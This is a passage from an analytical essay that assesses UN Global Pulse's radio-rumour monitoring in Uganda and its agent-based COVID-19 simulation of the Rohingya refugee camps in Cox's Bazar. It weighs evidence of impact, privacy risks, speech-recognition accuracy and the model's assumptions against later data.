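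Radio and social media also leave some people out. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis found that men spoke on talk shows much more often than women, and older men more than young people. Callers often had to pay for the call. Survey researchers can correct for such gaps by weighting under-represented groups more heavily, but radio analysts usually don't know a caller's age or income.

### Whether it changed what people did

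UN Global Pulse says that its work in Uganda improved public trust, and that as a result more people got vaccinated and followed containment measures. It adds that "precise measures of the impact of the data mining are not available".

The project aimed for its radio findings to shape 15 public health messages, and the results table in the trust fund's report gives the number achieved as 28. But the text of the same report says the lab could not monitor this indicator because nobody told it which rumours the committee had turned into messages. The report doesn't explain where the 28 came from, and the same row of the table also mentions a near-real-time dashboard that the weekly reports had replaced, so I would disregard the number.

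The claim about vaccination is weaker still, because vaccine supply grew so much that vaccinations would have risen steeply even without the radio work. By 8 August 2021, about 1.16 million of Uganda's 45 million people had received a dose, according to the Daily Monitor. That December, the country's supply was almost 20 million doses, according to the trust fund's account of a meeting that month.

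The work was probably still of some use. The committee kept receiving the reports for 35 weeks, and knowing that people were recommending herbs would help anyone writing health advice. How listening led to action is better documented elsewhere. Sommariva and colleagues describe how partners in Kenya kept a shared table of messages and updated it as new concerns came in. That doesn't show whether listeners changed their behaviour.

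The alliance's own evidence is a satisfaction survey, reported in the WHO's *Tackling the global infodemic*, in which 85% of respondents rated the alliance's weekly report between 8 and 10 out of 10. The ratings show that respondents liked the report, but not whether it changed what they did.

Delsol and Trithart (2023) found the same gap across the UN in *The UN's Response to the COVID-19 Infodemic*, written for the International Peace Institute, a think tank. They drew on a roundtable and interviews with 13 officials and experts. Many people credited the UN with a fast response, they reported, but there was little concrete evidence of what it had achieved. Most evaluations measured what people knew or clicked on, and few measured behaviour such as wearing masks.

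Delsol and Trithart also found that other UN bodies had not widely adopted the tools the UN built for itself, and that too few staff could analyse the results. Emergency grants paid for much of the work. Some donors later asked for evidence of impact, and funding fell when agencies struggled to provide that evidence.

The committee in Uganda could have gathered better evidence by recording which radio rumours it answered and then checking whether people repeated those rumours less often on air. The lab was already collecting most of the necessary data. Elsewhere, MIT researchers ran a randomised experiment in 16 countries on a UN campaign that asked people to pause before sharing posts. Delsol and Trithart report that the campaign made people about 10% less likely to share false headlines, although the evaluation is not public.

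### Privacy and free speech

People who call a radio show choose to speak in public, but they may not expect a UN office to record, transcribe and search what they say. Some give their name and location, and a voice can also identify someone.

According to Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, the lab kept its data on a secure server, discarded irrelevant recordings after each project and never released the raw material. It published overall patterns instead of individual opinions, and checked any audio extracts for privacy risks before using them as examples. These are sensible protections against exposing a caller. Delsol and Trithart found, however, that many commercial social media tools had few built-in privacy protections.

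The safeguards do less to limit a government's power to decide what counts as a rumour. One Ugandan quoted by the Daily Monitor called the country's epidemic a scam that benefited "corrupt oligarchs". Calling the epidemic a scam was false and dangerous, but the charge of corruption was a political accusation, made when officials faced scandals over stolen pandemic money. A committee led by a ministry has an obvious interest in treating both claims as misinformation.

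There is no evidence that the Ugandan committee used the radio reports against critics, but the same method could be used to monitor criticism if the list of keywords were changed. Muyobya reports that 18% of Ugandans don't feel free to say what they think, and that critics say repressive media laws encourage self-censorship. allAfrica's *Govt Eyes Ai Tool to Tackle Rising Nude, Explicit Content* (2026) reported in September that Uganda's communications regulator was buying an AI system to filter certain words and content before they spread online. Its stated targets are sexual and offensive material, but such a system could also filter political speech.

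Fear of being monitored would also damage the data. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis had already noted that people avoid some subjects on air because of stigma or fear of retribution. If callers thought the government was listening for forbidden opinions, the tool would pick up fewer of the doubts it was meant to find.

### Speech recognition for Ugandan languages in 2026

Speech recognition software for these languages is much better now. Researchers usually measure it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on people describing pictures in their own words. The lowest error rates were 11% for Luganda, 31% for Nyankole, 33% for Acholi, 43% for Soga and 45% for Masaaba, all spoken in Uganda.

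A good part of the improvement comes from more training data. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's Whisper model on increasing amounts of Luganda speech, mostly people reading aloud. The error rate fell from 48% with 10 hours of speech, about as much as the Kampala tool had, to 20% with 200 hours.

Radio callers are harder to transcribe, partly because many Ugandans switch between Luganda and English mid-sentence. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on this kind of speech from YouTube and podcasts. On only 1.2 hours of Luganda audio, word error rates ranged from 44% to 96%, even though the researchers told each system the main language. The lowest rate came from a system made by the researchers' own company, Intron Health, and no other system got below 50%.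 Even the best result on this conversational speech is not obviously better than the 2017 prototype's, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

The fixed vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it was, because many current systems build words from letters or fragments and can at least produce a guess at a name that wasn't in their training data. *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages* (2021) describes another approach, which searches Luganda radio audio directly for keywords without transcribing it. In principle, a team using this method could add a new vaccine's name by recording a few people saying it.

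Global Pulse no longer seems to use this technology on Ugandan radio. UN Global Pulse describes the tool in the history section of its Uganda page and says the office now aims to form partnerships for digital innovation. The alliance's social listening lasted longer, with the WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024) covering a week that ended in June 2024. Other groups are still collecting Ugandan radio speech. In January 2026, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) released over 350 short clips from four northern stations, all in English so far, with Acholi and other local languages to follow.

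## Simulating COVID-19 in the Rohingya refugee camps

Global Pulse also had to work around missing data in its other large pandemic project. Over 900,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority who fled violence in Myanmar, live in refugee camps in the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh. About 75% of families share a shelter with another family, so the average shelter holds seven people. Health workers confirmed the first case of COVID-19 there in mid-May 2020 but tested few people. By March 2021 they had done almost 30,000 tests and found about 400 cases, according to *Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshis benefit from inclusive COVID-19 response* (2021) from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency.

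*Operational response simulation tool for epidemics within refugee and IDP settlements* (Aylett-Bullock, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2021) describes an agent-based model of the camps, which simulates many individuals as they move, meet and infect one another. The researchers set the rules themselves rather than using machine learning, and took the numbers from surveys and published research. The computer then calculated how the disease would spread.

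Global Pulse led the project with Durham University, UNHCR, the WHO and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The team rebuilt the June model, first used for England, to reflect life in the camps, the kind of local adaptation requested in the call for cooperation. UNHCR wanted to know how many people might catch the virus and which measures would do most to slow it, but the team tried to answer only the second question.

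### The virtual population

The team first made a "digital twin" of the Kutupalong-Balukhali Expansion Site, where most of the refugees live. They used census data to set the number of people of each age and sex in each block. They grouped these virtual people into households and the households into shelters, then added the places where people mix, such as food distribution centres, religious centres, latrines and water pumps. They assigned existing illnesses to some of the virtual people using national figures for Myanmar.

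Each virtual person starts the day in a shelter and then has four opportunities to go somewhere. UN Global Pulse's *Using computer simulations in refugee settlements* follows a virtual 35-year-old called Abdul, who might go to a distribution centre to collect food for his family. Chance decides where he goes, but the odds depend on his age and sex. Walker, Aylett-Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *A mixed-method approach to determining contact matrices in the Cox's Bazar refugee settlement*, give the formula. Each possible activity has an hourly rate λ, and the probability of doing any of them during a time step of length Δt is

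P = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)Δt)

Suppose Abdul's rates add up to 0.2 per hour. The chance that he leaves the shelter during a two-hour step is then 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. If he leaves, the program picks an activity with probability proportional to its rate, so an activity with half the total rate accounts for half of his trips on average.

In the simulation, the chance that an infectious person passes the virus to others in the same place depends on how long they are together, whether they are indoors and what kind of contact they have. Each newly infected person then follows one of several courses of illness, from no symptoms to death in hospital. The team took the odds of each course from UK data and adjusted them for the illnesses common among people from Myanmar, which raised the risk of severe disease mainly between the ages of 20 and 70. Simulated people who recover cannot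 catch the virus again.

Each run of the simulation produces daily infection figures for every camp. Because the team made many runs, it built an interactive dashboard with maps and charts to help officials see how much a result depended on the assumptions. In ten runs of the school experiment, for example, the height of the peak varied a lot, but the geographical pattern of infections hardly changed.

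### Comparing policies instead of forecasting cases

The simulations began with 88 infected people, placed in the camps according to data from 24 May 2020. Each case initially infected about two to three others. In the baseline, people with mild symptoms were supposed to quarantine in their shelters, but the team set compliance at 30%, so they had a 70% chance of breaking quarantine at each time step. If those chances are independent, a patient with four opportunities to go out each day would stay in quarantine all day less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴).

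The camps' case counts were too incomplete to fit the model to, so Aylett-Bullock and colleagues ran the same virtual settlement with and without each policy and compared the timing and height of the peak and the total number of infections. If the virus is somewhat more infectious than they assumed, both runs are wrong in the same direction, and the comparison may still identify the better policy. But the comparison may be wrong when an assumption favours one policy over the other.

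### Home care or isolation centres

Health officials had set up isolation and treatment centres for people who tested positive but did not need a hospital. The team compared these centres with home care, and favoured the centres by assuming that every patient with symptoms went to one. In the first set of runs, patients stayed for 10 days and the team varied the average delay before they arrived. In the second, the delay was two days and the team varied the length of stay. Infections were not much lower than with home care in either set, so the team suggested keeping the beds for people who needed hospital treatment.

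The likely explanation is that people in a crowded shelter infect one another before anyone has symptoms. This explanation depends on how infectious people are at each stage of the illness, which the team had to assume. Moving the peak of infectiousness by 10% in either direction made little difference, though 10% is a narrow range for a new disease.

Isolation had a larger role in the only other agent-based model of a refugee camp from this period. Gilman, Mahroof-Shaffi and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling interventions to control COVID-19 outbreaks in a refugee camp*, simulated the Moria camp in Greece and found that masks combined with efficient isolation reduced infections and sometimes prevented an epidemic. This is a reason for caution about applying the Cox's Bazar result elsewhere, though it doesn't contradict that result, because masks may have accounted for most of the effect.

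### More masks or better masks

For the second experiment, virtual people wore masks everywhere except in shelters and children's play groups. The team reduced the intensity of contact in each place, β, to

β* = (1 − C × E)β

where C is compliance, the share of people wearing masks correctly, and E is efficacy, which depends on the material and on wear from washing and reuse.

The team treated a single layer of cotton, worn correctly, as 50% effective. If half of the people wear such masks, C × E is 0.25, and contact intensity falls by 25%. Raising compliance to 75% makes the fall 37.5%, while raising efficacy to 80% instead makes it 40%. The simulated peaks were also similar in these two cases, so getting more people to wear cheap, reusable masks can do nearly as well as supplying better ones. It is probably easier too, because refugees can make cotton masks themselves, while surgical masks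 have to be imported.

The 25% fall in contact intensity cut total infections by 50%, because preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed, including inside shelters, where most transmission took place. However, the team counted infections only up to a fixed day, so some infections may have been delayed rather than prevented. The simulation also had people wearing masks from the first day of the epidemic, which no real campaign could have achieved.

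### Reopening the learning centres

The camps' roughly 1,200 learning centres closed in March 2020. Children normally attended one of several daily two-hour sessions. When the team reopened the centres under normal conditions in the simulation, the virus spread faster and infected more people, and it soon passed from children to the adults in their shelters.

This result depended more on guesswork than the others did. Children who are out of school still meet, and nobody knew how intense their contact was when playing outside compared with in a classroom. When the team varied the intensity of outdoor contact, some runs with open centres became hard to distinguish from runs with closed ones, although the averages still differed.

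The team then simulated ways to make reopening safer. Having each child attend every other day delayed the peak and reduced infections. Opening 10 to 100 extra centres had almost no effect because there were already 1,200. Reducing the intensity of classroom contact worked best, but it had to fall to somewhere between 20% and 35% of normal before the epidemic looked much as it did with the centres closed. By the mask formula, cotton masks with 50% efficacy would only reduce the intensity to 50% of normal, even if everyone wore one correctly, so the centres would also need physical distancing and better ventilation.

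### Checking the model against the camps

Truelove, Abrahim and colleagues (2020) had already made the kind of forecast that Global Pulse's team avoided. In *The potential impact of COVID-19 in refugee camps in Bangladesh and beyond*, they extended the standard epidemic equations to include a group for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Assuming a population of 600,000 and no effective countermeasures, they predicted about 421,500 infections within a year if transmission was low, 546,800 if it was moderate and 589,800 if it was high. They expected between 2,040 and 2,880 deaths.

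The best check on these figures is a blood survey that Rahman, Khan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies among Forcibly Displaced Myanmar Nationals in Cox's Bazar*. They tested 3,446 people from all 34 camps in December 2020 and estimated that 48.3% had antibodies. In a population of about 860,000, that is about 415,000 people, roughly a thousand times the number of cases that health workers had confirmed by the following March. The test may have picked up some antibodies to other coronaviruses, but no plausible correction would explain such a large difference, so Global Pulse's team was right not to rely on case counts.

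A 48% infection rate after seven months is closest to Truelove and colleagues' low scenario, in which 70% of people caught the virus within a year. The comparison is rough because the real camps had masks and closed schools. At the forecast's average fatality rate of 0.48%, 415,000 infections would have caused about 2,000 deaths, but UNHCR reported 10 by March 2021, and Rahman and colleagues give a total of 42 by March 2022. Many deaths probably went unrecorded, and the disease may have been milder than expected. The refugees' youth can't fully explain the gap because Truelove and colleagues had already allowed for it.

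Global Pulse's model could have a similar problem, since it took its estimate of the risk of severe illness from UK data and then raised that estimate. The problem would affect the three experiments less because they measured infections rather than deaths.

A bigger problem is that the simulations were out of date by January 2021, when Aylett-Bullock and colleagues first posted their results, although officials who worked with them may have seen earlier versions. The simulations started with 88 infected people and nobody immune, but about half of the refugees had antibodies by that January. Masks would still have helped, though the results no longer showed by how much.

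The team named the lack of real data for checking its predictions as one of the main limitations, and suggested using the blood survey for this. Walker and colleagues later tested the model's contact patterns. UNHCR staff had asked 308 residents in October and November 2020 how many people they met in each type of place, and the researchers used the answers to improve these patterns. The simulated contacts then mostly matched the survey. This is a useful check that the program works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts infections accurately, because the survey supplied inputs to the model and recorded only meetings.

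### What changed in the camps

UN Global Pulse says that its results helped UNHCR preserve refugees' freedom of movement within the camps by showing that patients could safely isolate at home. But in mid-2021 the authorities still did not allow Rohingya patients to do this, according to Cox's Bazar Health Sector's *Rohingya Refugee Crisis in Cox's Bazar District, Bangladesh* (2021). Most people in the isolation centres had mild cases, even though some centres were at times 90% full. The Health Sector, which coordinates medical aid in the camps, cited admission figures and national treatment guidelines to argue for changing the rule to free up beds. In August, a new 40-bed isolation centre opened for refugees with mild symptoms, NTV Online (2021) reported.

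The idea of home care also predated the published results. In July 2020, refugee health workers were already training to look after COVID-19 patients at home in case the centres filled up, according to UNHCR's *Refugee health workers lead COVID-19 battle in Bangladesh camps* (2020). UNHCR may have used the simulation privately to argue against stricter measures, and there would be little public record of that. However, the camps did have movement restrictions, which the Health Sector thought had probably reduced use of health services in spring 2021.

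UN Global Pulse also says that the mask results "sparked a campaign" for refugees to make their own. Masks were common in the camps. Aid organisations had distributed them, mostly cloth ones, before the team published its results, and *Conducting activities in COVID-19 pandemic situation* (2021), an order from the Refugee Relief and Repatriation Commissioner, required people to wear them during activities there. These facts don't show where the idea for a sewing campaign came from.

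UNHCR reports that the learning centres reopened in September 2021, after 18 months, for two days a week. This schedule resembles the reduced attendance that the team had simulated. At least one charity also stocked its schools with reusable masks, according to Children on the Edge's *Flowers and chocolates welcome children back to school in Bangladesh after 18 months of closures* (2021). But Save the Children's *Rohingya refugee children back in the classroom after one of world's longest school closures* attributes the government's decision to a fall in the share of positive tests, from over 30% in early August to around 5%. Bangladeshi schools had reopened ten days earlier. The simulation may have influenced how the centres operated, but there is little sign that it determined when they reopened.

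UN Global Pulse's summary of the school results is also less exact than the research. It says schools can reopen safely if teachers wear masks and half of the children attend at a time, in mainly open-air bamboo classrooms. The team's safest simulation runs relied on a much larger reduction in contact than teachers' masks alone could provide, and its paper notes that some classrooms appeared to be small concrete rooms.

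### Models for other settlements

Most refugee settlements had no model of their own. Aylett-Bullock, Gilman and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological modelling in refugee and internally displaced people settlements*, searched for models of COVID-19 in such places and found ten papers. They warned that figures from one place may not hold in another, a point also made in the survey's follow-up paper, and advised officials to compare several models instead of seeking a single best one. They also wanted modellers and aid agencies to agree on data sharing before the next emergency. They were also concerned that governments could use a model to justify restricting refugees' movement, so modellers need to consider the consequences of their results before releasing them.

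Global Pulse and Durham have since used the Cox's Bazar model to study how to lay out new camps. In *Mitigating Disease Spread by Design in Refugee and IDP Camps*, Zarpellon, Aylett-Bullock and colleagues (2026) simulated square camps with the population profile of Zaatari, a camp in Jordan. The location of shared facilities made little difference in a camp of about 59,000 people. In a camp of about 242,000, placing them around the edge led to a substantially lower peak than placing them along the central axes, possibly because each person shared facilities with fewer others. The researchers call this a proof of concept and still need to repeat the runs with different random numbers. The best layout for slowing disease may be unsafe in other ways, since existing guidelines advise against putting schools on the edge of a camp.
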